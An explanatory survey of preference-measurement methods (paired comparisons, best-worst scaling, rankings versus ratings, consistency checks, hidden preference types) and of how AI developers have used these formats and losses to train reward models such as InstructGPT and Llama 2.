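The answer to R's question depends on the purpose. Four sets per person are enough to estimate a group's average utilities, provided that the researcher assigns the blocks at random and the whole design is connected, but establishing one person's ranking of a long list would require relying heavily on other people's answers. Four sets also allow few consistency checks, and none if no two sets share an item. R's shortlist would allow more checks, but only among the items each person already liked.

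### What each check needs

Circles are only one kind of inconsistency. Checks for other kinds need fewer questions, but those questions must still all be in the same person's block.

| Check | What one person must see | Chance that random answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triad | Three pairs from three different sets | 75% |
| Repeated pair | The same two items twice | 50% |
| Repeated best-worst set of three | The same three items twice | 17% |
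| Dominated option | Two options, one of them better in every way | 50% |
| Adding or removing an item | Two items together, then again with a third | 50% |

The result of one repeated best-worst question is weak evidence about one person's consistency, even though its six possible answers make it look like the strictest test, because careful people often change their answers too. Someone who picks the best and then the worst of three items with strengths of 5, 3 and 1 will repeat her exact answer only 28% of the time. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on designing choice experiments, points out that changing an answer doesn't violate random utility theory, which predicts some changes.

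Repeated questions give more information about a whole sample. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* found that only 57.9% of choices were the same when a set reappeared, but the overall share choosing each option did not differ significantly the second time. An analyst looking only at the totals would have concluded that preferences were stable.

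A test with a dominated option needs only one choice set, so it fits into any block. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* found such tests in 28 of 112 health studies, and the share of people choosing the worse option ranged from 0% to 21%. These tests work only if everyone agrees which option is better, which rules them out for items such as life values. A researcher could instead check attention with a question that has a known answer, such as ranking four numbers by size.

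Some of these failures are ordinary error. If the better option's utility is higher by 2, the model predicts that 12% of people will still choose the worse one. The same review compared actual with predicted failures in 15 choice sets, and the excess was statistically significant in only two.

No two sets in the seven-set design share a pair of items, so researchers using it cannot repeat Robinson and colleagues' second test, in which they added an item to an earlier pair.

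Researchers seldom test for circles. Of the 55 summaries that Johnson and colleagues collected, only three included a transitivity test. None of the three found a failure, but three tests are too few to show that circles are rare. Stability tests failed most often. The most common test was for attribute dominance, where one feature, such as price, seems to decide every answer.

Blocking also weakens that test. Suppose the cheaper option in each pair is as likely as not to be the better one in other respects. Someone who ignores price then has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the cheaper option every time in a block of four paired choices, compared with 1 in 65,536 in a block of 16.

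An analyst can check consistency without special questions by measuring how well a fitted model predicts each person's answers. The root likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the person's choices. If these were 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the root likelihood is 0.74, while guessing between two options would give 0.5. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas compared this measure with the two usual checks, repeated and dominated questions, in four new data sets. Both checks did considerably worse than the root likelihood in all but one scenario, and they took the place of questions that could have provided information about preferences.

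The root likelihood uses every answer, which makes it attractive for blocked designs. But when each person gives few answers, unusual tastes can look like carelessness on this measure, as in the Sparse designs described earlier.

### Ways to restore the checks

One remedy is to put a common set in every block. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a survey that divided 32 sets into four blocks of eight and added the same question, which had a dominated option, to every block. This question took up one of the nine that each person answered. It let the researchers check every respondent's attention in the same way and compare people in different blocks.

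An ordinary common set also lets us compare blocks, but it doesn't automatically test anyone's consistency. It has to connect with the person's other sets. Suppose we add ABC to three blocks that would otherwise contain two sets each:

| Block | Triad that could be circular |
|---|---|
| ABC, ADE, BDF | A, B, D |
| ABC, BEG, CEF | B, C, E |
| ABC, AFG, CDG | A, C, G |

Each person now has one testable triad instead of none. If we had put ADE with AFG, BDF with BEG, and CDG with CEF, the common set would have added no tests, because the three sets in each block would overlap only at one shared item. How the researcher groups the sets can therefore determine whether the same number of questions gives one check per person or none.

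A second remedy is to make the sets within a block overlap more. Instead of four sets from the seven-item design, we could give Ben every set of three from A, B, C and D:

ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD

Ben would judge six pairs twice each instead of twelve pairs once. We could test all four triads and see how often his judgment of a pair changed. A change might be due to the different third item in the set rather than instability. The same is true of Jacoby's survey. The main drawback is that we would learn nothing from Ben about E, F and G. Seven versions of the survey, each with a different group of four items, could still cover every pair equally across the sample.

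Jacoby's complete set of triads takes this approach furthest. *Checking for Systematic Value Preferences Using the Method of Triads* also applied it to five values and found that Americans' preferences were clearly structured. But the number of sets grows quickly, from ten for five items to 120 for ten items, and Jacoby considers the method too long for routine surveys. The additional questions didn't improve prediction in that survey either. Rankings explained 35% of the variation in party identification, compared with 23% for triad scores. The two measures came from different waves of the survey, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that answers can be useful even when their consistency is hard to check.

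The third remedy is to have a small subsample answer every question. If 100 people complete all seven sets and 15% of them produce more circles than a chosen limit, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. This gives a reasonable estimate of how common inconsistency is, if the 100 people are typical and the longer survey doesn't tire them. But the subsample can't be used to identify the careless people in the main sample, and this remedy is impractical for a design as long as the 256 obesity questions.

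One or two shared checks per block are probably enough for a study that only needs group averages. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* repeated the fifth question near the end and finished with a question that included a dominated option, so each person answered two extra questions. If the researcher wants to report each person's order of the items, overlapping sets are worth the added effort, because without them there is little evidence that the order comes from the person's answers rather than from the model. A complete subsample is most useful when the study is about consistency itself.

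### What to do with people who fail

In the review of dominance tests, 46% of the studies that used one excluded participants because of the results. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, object to such exclusions because some answers that look irrational reflect valid preferences. Someone who always picks the cheapest treatment may care about cost more than anything else the survey varied. They add that deletion can make the sample less representative and the estimates less precise, and that random utility models may be able to accommodate such answers.

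The reasons people give for failing support some of this caution. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, by MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, analyses a survey in which 34 of 201 respondents failed a test. Between 38% and 42% of the failures had an explanation other than ignoring features or using a shortcut. MacDonald and colleagues recommend treating a failure as an unexpected answer that needs investigation.

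Blocking gives two further reasons not to delete people automatically. Ana's block allows no circles and Ben's allows four, so only people with Ben's block can fail. If a fifth of them fail and the analyst deletes them, the analyst loses some answers about B to G but none about A. The analyst is then comparing items judged by a screened group with one judged by an unscreened group.

Deleting people who produce circles also tends to remove those who like the items about equally. Someone who is indifferent among three items produces a circle 25% of the time, compared with 16% for someone whose preferences give the items strengths of 5, 3 and 1. The people who remain have stronger preferences on average than the original sample, so the estimated differences between items will be too large.

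Keeping everyone also has a drawback, since careless answers pull the estimates closer together. MacDonald and colleagues found that two of their estimates changed significantly when they used a model that separated out people who seemed to decide based on a single feature. An analyst can check how much this matters by fitting the model with and without the people who failed the checks. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* did this with 161 Australians, of whom 77% passed a repeated question and 91% passed a test of whether they preferred better options. Excluding those who failed the second test made no difference to the estimates. Excluding those who failed the first made the estimates less precise but didn't change the relative size of the effects. The researchers kept all the responses.

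## What do comparisons leave unknown about people's values?

Even if Ana passes every consistency check and we know her exact order of the five responses, we don't know whether she thinks any of them is good, because comparisons have no zero point. We also don't know how much she cares about the differences, because comparisons can't separate intensity from random error, or whether she cares more than Ben does, because they provide no common scale for different people. Pooling many people's answers loses more information, because very different populations can produce the same comparisons.

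### Finding a zero point

Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the model's predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that the same is true of a reward model's scores. People compare responses to the same request, so the added number can differ between requests. A response that scores 8 on one request therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

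A best-minus-worst score of zero means only that people pick an item as best and as worst equally often. Even in a list of terrible options, some would score above zero.

A researcher can find a meaningful zero, the point separating acceptable items from unacceptable ones, by also asking whether the items are acceptable. This is called anchored best-worst scaling. In *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling*, Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021) compared four ways of asking. Each person answered 12 best-worst questions, each about three of nine items. After each question, one group said whether all, some or none of the three items were acceptable. A second group said how many were acceptable, and a third judged only the middle item, the one left after they had picked the best and worst. The fourth group judged all nine items at the end.

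The model treats the boundary of acceptability like one more item, with a utility t:

P(item is acceptable) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(item) − t))]

Subtracting t from every utility moves the zero to the boundary. In the first study, 496 people chose the organizations they were most and least likely to donate to. In the second, 306 people chose among actions that protect the environment. These are some average results from the groups that judged the middle item:

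| Item | Utility | Boundary t | Anchored utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS Kinderdorf, a children's charity | 2.72 | 0.83 | 1.89 |
| PETA, an animal rights group | 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.73 |
| Using a reusable shopping bag | 1.72 | −2.22 | 3.94 |
| Buying glass bottles | −1.26 | −2.22 | 0.96 |

The average respondent was likely to do all nine of the actions, including buying glass bottles, which ranked last. But the average respondent was likely to donate to only the top two of the nine organizations, and unlikely to donate to PETA, which ranked third.

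All the versions put the same items above the boundary. Beisecker and colleagues recommend asking whether the middle item is acceptable, because people contradicted themselves least often on that question. In the first study, people classified 92% of items consistently when asked about the middle item, compared with 82% when asked how many items were acceptable. However, the middle-item question also gave them fewer chances to contradict themselves. Calling the middle item acceptable implies that the best one is too, but doesn't show whether the worst one is, while saying how many are acceptable classifies all three. In simulations, asking how many items were acceptable located the boundary most accurately.

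The zero still depends on what "acceptable" means, since someone may admire a charity but be unlikely to donate to it. It can also depend on how the question is asked. Beisecker and colleagues cite studies of ordinary choice experiments in which people rejected every option about twice as often when they could do so in a separate question as when "none" was one of the options. They found no such problem with best-worst questions, but they had only two studies.

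### Intensity and random error

If Ana chooses A over E in 83% of repeated comparisons, we can't tell how much she cares about the difference. A strong preference could produce that percentage if she answers carelessly, and so could a weak one if she is careful. Utilities estimated from her choices measure only the gap between A and E relative to the size of her random errors.

Even the relative size of two gaps depends on the assumed shape of the errors. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to E 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and E is 11.3 times the gap between A and B. With normally distributed errors, it is 9.2 times that gap.

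Including a price, as in the study of obesity policies, gives a more useful unit because the size of the errors cancels out of willingness to pay. But a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so willingness to pay doesn't show who cares more.

Comparisons can't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. If Ben's estimated utilities are twice as large as Ana's, he may have stronger preferences or may answer more consistently, and more comparisons would not settle which. An analyst who averages their utilities usually assumes that both make equally large errors, which in effect treats consistency as a measure of how much someone cares.

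### Should people rank their values or rate them?

Ratings seem to avoid this problem, since people can say how important each value is by itself. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to ask people to rate values this way. Milton Rokeach, whose survey made rankings popular, gave people two lists of 18 values and asked them to put each list in order of importance.

Shalom Schwartz developed a rival survey that uses ratings. People rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to their values). *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) gives several reasons for using ratings. People can reject a value by rating it −1, whereas a value they rank last may still be important to them. They can give two values the same rating, and don't have to compare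 values that seem incommensurable, such as health and social order. Researchers can also use longer lists, and can add a value without changing the other ratings.

The best argument for ranking comes from a definition that Schwartz himself accepts. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003), he writes that the relative importance of values guides action. Going to church, for example, may promote tradition and security at the expense of pleasure and independence. If people act on such trade-offs, it makes sense to ask about them directly. Schwartz replies that people are usually only loosely aware of these conflicts, so a ranking requires sharper preferences than they use in everyday life.

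Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used a 1980 national American survey to compare partial rankings with ratings. The two methods produced similar orders of values for the sample as a whole, but different results about how individuals differ. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the experiment in that survey, describes how 973 parents judged 13 qualities that a child might have. Some parents chose the three most desirable qualities and the single most desirable of those, then did the same for the least important. Others rated every quality from 1 to 5.

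The average orders from the rankings and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.97, and honesty came first in both. In the rankings, parents differed mainly along one line, from those who valued self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, to those who valued conformity, such as obedience and good manners. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity formed two separate scales with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

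The report attributes this correlation to some parents' habit of rating everything highly. Once this habit was removed statistically, the parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in their preference for self-direction over conformity with rankings, and 27% with ratings. The report therefore concludes that it is hard to reject rankings in favour of ratings.

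This supports using rankings to measure which of the two a parent favours. But some parents may really care more than others about both, so the positive correlation may not be only a habit. A parent who feels strongly about obedience and curiosity could give the same ranking as one who cares little about either. Their ratings would differ, but so would the ratings of two parents who cared equally and used the scale differently.

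A common remedy is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also any real differences in how much they care overall. It also removes the zero point, so the adjusted ratings leave out much the same information as rankings do.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) concluded that ratings are more valid. Earlier studies reviewed in the 1980 report found that rankings were slightly more stable over time than ratings but took about three times as long. Schwartz's survey partly combines the two methods by using a best-worst choice to anchor a rating scale: people choose and rate their most and least important values before rating the rest.

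### A divided population and a random one

Comparisons can also leave differences between people unknown. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, everyone answers at random. A researcher collects answers without recording who gave them.

| Answers collected | Divided population | Random population |
|---|---|---|
| One pair from each person | 50–50 for every pair | 50–50 for every pair |
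| Single best choice from all three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |
| Best-worst choice or full ranking | Two answers, 50% each | Six answers, 17% each |
| A–B and B–C from the same person | Two combinations, 50% each | Four combinations, 25% each |

If each person compares only one pair, the two populations look identical, however many people take part. Asking each person to choose the best of all three options is enough to tell them apart. B ties with both of the other options in the paired comparisons, but nobody in the divided population likes it best. The populations would still differ with some random error in people's choices. If each half had utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for its first, second and third choices, B would be chosen as best 12% of the time instead of never.

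Asking each person about several pairs also works, as long as the data link that person's answers. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Storing an anonymous identification number with each answer preserves this link and takes almost no effort. Without the number, pooling the answers hides the division, just as it can hide an individual's circular preferences.

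The problem also arises with uneven splits. In paired data, two people with opposite utilities look the same as two people answering at random. A population in which 60% rank the items A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A therefore gives the same results as one in which 20% rank them A, B, C and everyone else answers at random. In both, 60% of answers favour A over B. A developer might want to offer the first population two versions of a chatbot, but would have no reason to do so for the second.

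*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third explanation for a 50–50 result. People may have no preference, or be unable to compare the items, and pick one only because the question requires it. Researchers can find out how common this is by letting people decline to choose, and how much of the disagreement lasts by asking the same person the same question twice.

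To measure lasting disagreement, we can score a choice of the first item as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. Each person has an average score over many imagined repetitions, and τ is the variance of these averages between people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with herself = τ/2

In the divided population, two people disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with herself, so τ is 1. In the random population, both rates are 50%, so τ is 0.

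In Kaufman and colleagues' study of electoral districts, two workers disagreed about which district was more compact 46% of the time, and a worker disagreed with her own earlier answer 35% of the time. The formula therefore gives a τ of 0.22. Workers contradicted themselves about three quarters as often as they contradicted each other, so most of the disagreement did not come from lasting differences of opinion.

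The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from her preferences. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, a random choice will look like a lasting opinion. The two-week gap in the district study makes this unlikely, but it is a risk when the same question is asked again within minutes. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated answers that fit its assumptions.

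### One choice from three options

Showing a third item helps well beyond this example. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that an analyst cannot recover the full range of preferences in a population from one paired comparison per person, even with infinitely many people. In the proof, half the people have exactly the opposite utilities to the other half, so every pair ends in a tie whatever those utilities are.

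With three or more options, it becomes possible, and people need to name only the best. (The paper calls such answers "incomplete" rankings, but they are partial rankings in the sense used here.) The result comes from a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012, and it rests on several assumptions:

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as a response's relevance and style, and her errors follow the Gumbel distribution.
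- The features vary continuously, and some choice sets contain options that hardly differ.
- People's weights are unrelated to the requests and responses they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine their distribution.

The third assumption is reasonable when questions are assigned at random. It is doubtful on a website such as Chatbot Arena, where people write their own requests and programmers are more likely to ask about code.

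The first assumption also implies that each person obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People sometimes violate this by favouring a middle option as a compromise. If that happened in the divided population, B would win more often and the division would be harder to see. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of answers, so it doesn't show how many are enough.

The alternative is to collect many pairs from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can identify that person's weights if the pairs are varied enough, but the person must answer at least as many questions as there are features, and a reward model may use thousands. An analyst can still learn something from fewer answers. In the divided population, for example, two linked pairs reveal the split.

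To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues developed a version of DPO that looks for hidden types of people. The method starts with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type. It estimates from each person's answers how likely they are to belong to each type, then trains each copy, giving more weight to people who probably belong to its type. It then repeats these two steps.

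They tested it on simulated people who chose phrases that suited their personalities. Two of the three types had exactly opposite preferences, and each person answered once. The table shows the share of new preferences that the best-matching model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, the opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, types ignored | 53% | 51% | 67% |
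| Types inferred from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True types known, with plenty of data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

As the theory predicts, choices among three helped the two opposing types, but only modestly. The method was still far less accurate than one that knew the true types, and it did slightly worse on the third type. Some of the gain may have come simply from asking for more information, since a best choice from three provides about as much as 1.3 paired comparisons even when everyone agrees.

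A second test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people who each answered 32 paired questions. Inferring types made the predictions slightly more accurate than ordinary DPO for two countries and slightly less accurate for the other two. The theorem gives a good reason to include some questions with three options, but none of these experiments had real people choose among three real responses.

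### Fitting one set of utilities to people who differ

Most reward models ignore these differences and fit a single set of utilities to everyone's answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that such a model orders the items by their Borda count if every pair appears equally often. An item's Borda count is the average chance that a person prefers it to one of the others, and is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot.

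The order learned from pooled comparisons can differ from the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users prefer the response without them in four out of five comparisons.

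The two orders agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the difference by showing that the standard method gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Suppose seven people out of ten prefer A to B by one unit and three prefer B to A by three units. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so A wins 53% of all comparisons, even though B's average utility is 0.2 units higher. If the three people preferred B by 30 units instead, A would still win 51% of the time, because those three already chose B almost every time.

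But each person's unit is the size of their own random errors. Perhaps the three people care no more than the others but answer more carefully. In that case the standard method would be right to favour A, and averaging the estimated utilities would give careful people extra influence. We can't tell from comparisons which description is correct, because they don't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

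Aouad and colleagues propose a method that learns only which item most people prefer in each pair, ignoring the size of the majority. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the item with the higher average utility. In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, the method ordered 8% of pairs differently from the population's average preferences, compared with 12% for the standard method. It recovers the order of the items but not how far apart they are. It also fails in the example with ten people, where preferences aren't symmetric and most answers favour A.

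A further problem is that the result can depend on which items the researcher happens to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people:

| Response | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

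If the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the data, DPO favours the second response. If it makes up 4%, DPO favours the first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The analysis by Pukdee and colleagues helps explain why. Paired data contain only the chance that people prefer one item to another in each context. When no single set of utilities can reproduce all these chances, fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the closest match, and pairs that appear more often count for more. If the model were correct, this weighting would make no difference in a large enough sample.

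The example might seem contrived because the first two responses are very close. Shirali and colleagues therefore estimated utilities for different groups from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Changing how often each option appeared could change the order of the options in 20% of the questions and the top option in 9%. Most of the orders were stable, but a developer who looked only at the comparisons might not know which.

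The standard method can also favour an option that few people love. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but DPO favours them because they win just over half of their comparisons against each alternative. Shirali and colleagues treat this as a failure, but a developer who could offer only one length might reasonably see medium summaries as a fair compromise.

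Knowing which answers come from the same person helps here too. With two linked answers per person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of person answers every pair, they can recover average utility by keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees. This works because the odds of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms, the differences in utility, add up. In the example with ten people, unanimous votes for B would be 7.4 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly shows that B has the higher average. But the ten would agree only about once in 10,000 questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. They suggest learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

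Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect differences between people without knowing who gave each answer. Their method learns a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of answers scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of their method, which scored each response by the low end of its range, did so for 13%. However, the ranges depend on assumptions about how preferences vary. In the divided population, every pair is 50–50, so the method could not detect the division.

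These papers mostly use average utility as the standard, but that is a choice about fairness that can't be derived from the data. Shirali and colleagues note that a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When the question helps to form the answer

People may form some of their preferences while answering questions about them, which psychologists call preference construction. So far, we have assumed that the preferences already exist. A commuter probably knows whether she prefers the bus or the train, but she may never have considered whether security matters more to her than creativity, and her answer may depend on what the question brings to mind.

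The format can affect what people think about. A ranking makes them face conflicts between values that a rating scale lets them avoid. *The Measurement of Values for Children* points out that a list can also suggest qualities a parent would not have thought of. In the district study, sorting a whole set made people's answers more repeatable, but the task may have helped create the opinions it measured.

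High reliability is therefore weak evidence that a preference existed beforehand, since a format that leads people to construct the same preference each time will also give repeatable answers. Agreement between different formats is better evidence. In Liang and colleagues' study of life values, rankings and best-worst questions put the same five values at the top. Both formats force people to choose, however, so they could influence answers in the same way. Agreement between rankings and ratings is more convincing because the two tasks differ more. The parents' rankings and ratings agreed closely on the order of the 13 qualities, but only for the group as a whole. Earlier studies of Rokeach's values found much less agreement between an individual's rankings and ratings.

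Formats that disagree may be measuring different things, so it may be a mistake to ask which one reveals the true preference. Someone might rate freedom and security as equally important and still put freedom first when she has to choose. The rating is a better guide to what she would hate to lose, and the ranking to what she would do if she could not have both. No format is neutral between the two, so a researcher has to decide which one to learn about. Shirali and colleagues go further and question whether a reward function always exists. They advise against treating a trained AI system as a statement of what people collectively value, even if it is a useful tool for making decisions.

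## How have AI developers used these formats?

AI developers have used paired comparisons, single best choices and full rankings. They moved from pairs to longer formats between 2017 and 2022, then mostly went back to pairs, often also asking how strong the preference was. They usually chose a format to save reading time or to cover more requests, and seldom tested which one improved a reward model most.

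### From pairs to rankings and back

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. People could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted an "equal" answer as half a win for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect.

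Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their simulations with no human error, comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither was consistently better on the Atari games, however.

People comparing texts spend much of their time reading, so Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four responses to spread the effort of reading each request over more responses. After training on 5,000 such choices, a model that continued passages in a cheerful style beat the original model in 88% of human comparisons.

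OpenAI used pairs to train models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It switched to rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time to speed up data collection.

Meta used paired comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot, mainly to collect more varied requests, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Each annotator wrote a request, chose between two responses and said how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way.

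Text length helps explain these choices. In OpenAI's summary data, the average request was 336 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the average response only 35, so someone who compares four summaries instead of two reads 17% more. In Meta's data, requests averaged 31 tokens and responses 234, so showing four responses instead of two would nearly double the reading, leaving aside earlier turns of the conversation.

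A full ranking of four responses is worth about 3.8 paired comparisons by the method used earlier. For about the same amount of reading, Meta could get only two pairs, but they could cover two different requests instead of one. The added variety is relevant because a reward model has to judge responses to requests it has never seen. Meta left other formats for future work, so we don't know whether the extra variety was worth the lost comparisons.

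Pairs remained common in public datasets and products in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. LMArena, the website that grew out of Chatbot Arena, has released about 140,000 paired comparisons among 52 models, according to *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026). Nvidia's earlier dataset used pairs with strength ratings, and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is an open collection of human preferences that covers more tasks and languages. These examples provide little evidence about the private data that the leading companies use.

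### What strength ratings add

Llama 2's annotators rated the response they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". On new pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had rated it "significantly better", but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had rated it "negligibly better/unsure".

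Developers have used these ratings in different ways. In its 2022 method, Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, according to a company description quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train language models. Meta instead trained its reward model to put a larger gap between the scores when the preference was stronger.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared three training losses on the same data. Their annotators chose one of two responses and called it slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3). If "gap" is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and σ is the function that turns a gap into a Bradley-Terry probability, the losses are:

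- Regular: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

Suppose the model already gives the preferred response an 83% chance, which corresponds to a gap of 1.61. The penalties are then:

| Annotator's answer | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Better | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Much better | 0.18 | 1.61 | 0.55 |

With the margin loss, a strong preference counts as learned only when the gap between the two responses' scores is wide. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a comparison rated "much better" three times in the training data.

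Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known answers. The regular and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model already trained to predict ratings of helpfulness, the scores rose to 92.7% for the regular loss, 93.0% for the margin loss and 93.7% for the scaled loss. The scaled loss's lead of about one point could be partly due to chance on a test of this size. Meta dropped the margin when it trained Llama 3 because the margin helped less as the data grew.

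The ratings model alone scored 93.0%, slightly above all three models that learned only from pairs. This is one of the few direct tests of ratings against comparisons for the same responses, and it gives no reason to think that comparisons are always better for training. Ratings and comparisons do seem to complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

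Using strength also changes whose preferences win. Suppose 60 people find A slightly better than B, and 40 find B much better than A. The regular loss favours A, but the scaled loss gives each "much better" three times the weight of a "slightly better", so it favours B by 120 to 60. This recovers some of the information about intensity that plain comparisons lose, as long as "much better" means roughly the same thing to everyone.

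### Why InstructGPT kept each ranking together

When a labeller ranks nine responses, the ranking gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. OpenAI found that shuffling the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, fitting the training answers too closely and doing worse on new ones. Its reward models tended to overfit whenever they were trained on the same data more than once, and with shuffled pairs a response could affect eight separate updates within one pass.

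OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training batch as a single example. The model scored each of the nine responses once, the program used those scores to calculate a penalty for each of the 36 pairs, and the average penalty produced one update. This greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also required much less computation, because the model processed each response once instead of eight times.

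Averaging gives long and short rankings the same weight. By the earlier calculation, a ranking of nine similar responses carries about 3.2 times as much information as a ranking of four, so InstructGPT gave long rankings too little weight. Counting every pair equally would have given them too much, since nine responses form six times as many pairs as four.

### Whole rankings or split pairs

InstructGPT's loss breaks each ranking into pairs, the Plackett-Luce loss uses the ranking as a whole, and Ziegler and colleagues' loss uses only the best choice. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and a labeller ranks them in that order. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three scores up or down.

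| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice only | +0.44 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.44 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Split pairs, averaged | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

With only the best choice, B's score falls the most, because the model doesn't learn that B beat C. The other two losses change the scores in almost the same proportions. The split pairs change them less overall, but a developer can correct this with larger training steps.

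Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods find the right utilities given enough data, if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and utility is a weighted sum of known features. They also proved that the full formula uses large samples more efficiently. In simulations with rankings of four and nine items, its error was smaller, and its advantage was larger with nine.

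The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, but we can calculate it for responses of similar quality. In that case, splitting requires about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy. These increases are small, and real labellers may not follow the Plackett-Luce model anyway. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues described earlier, splitting even did slightly better.

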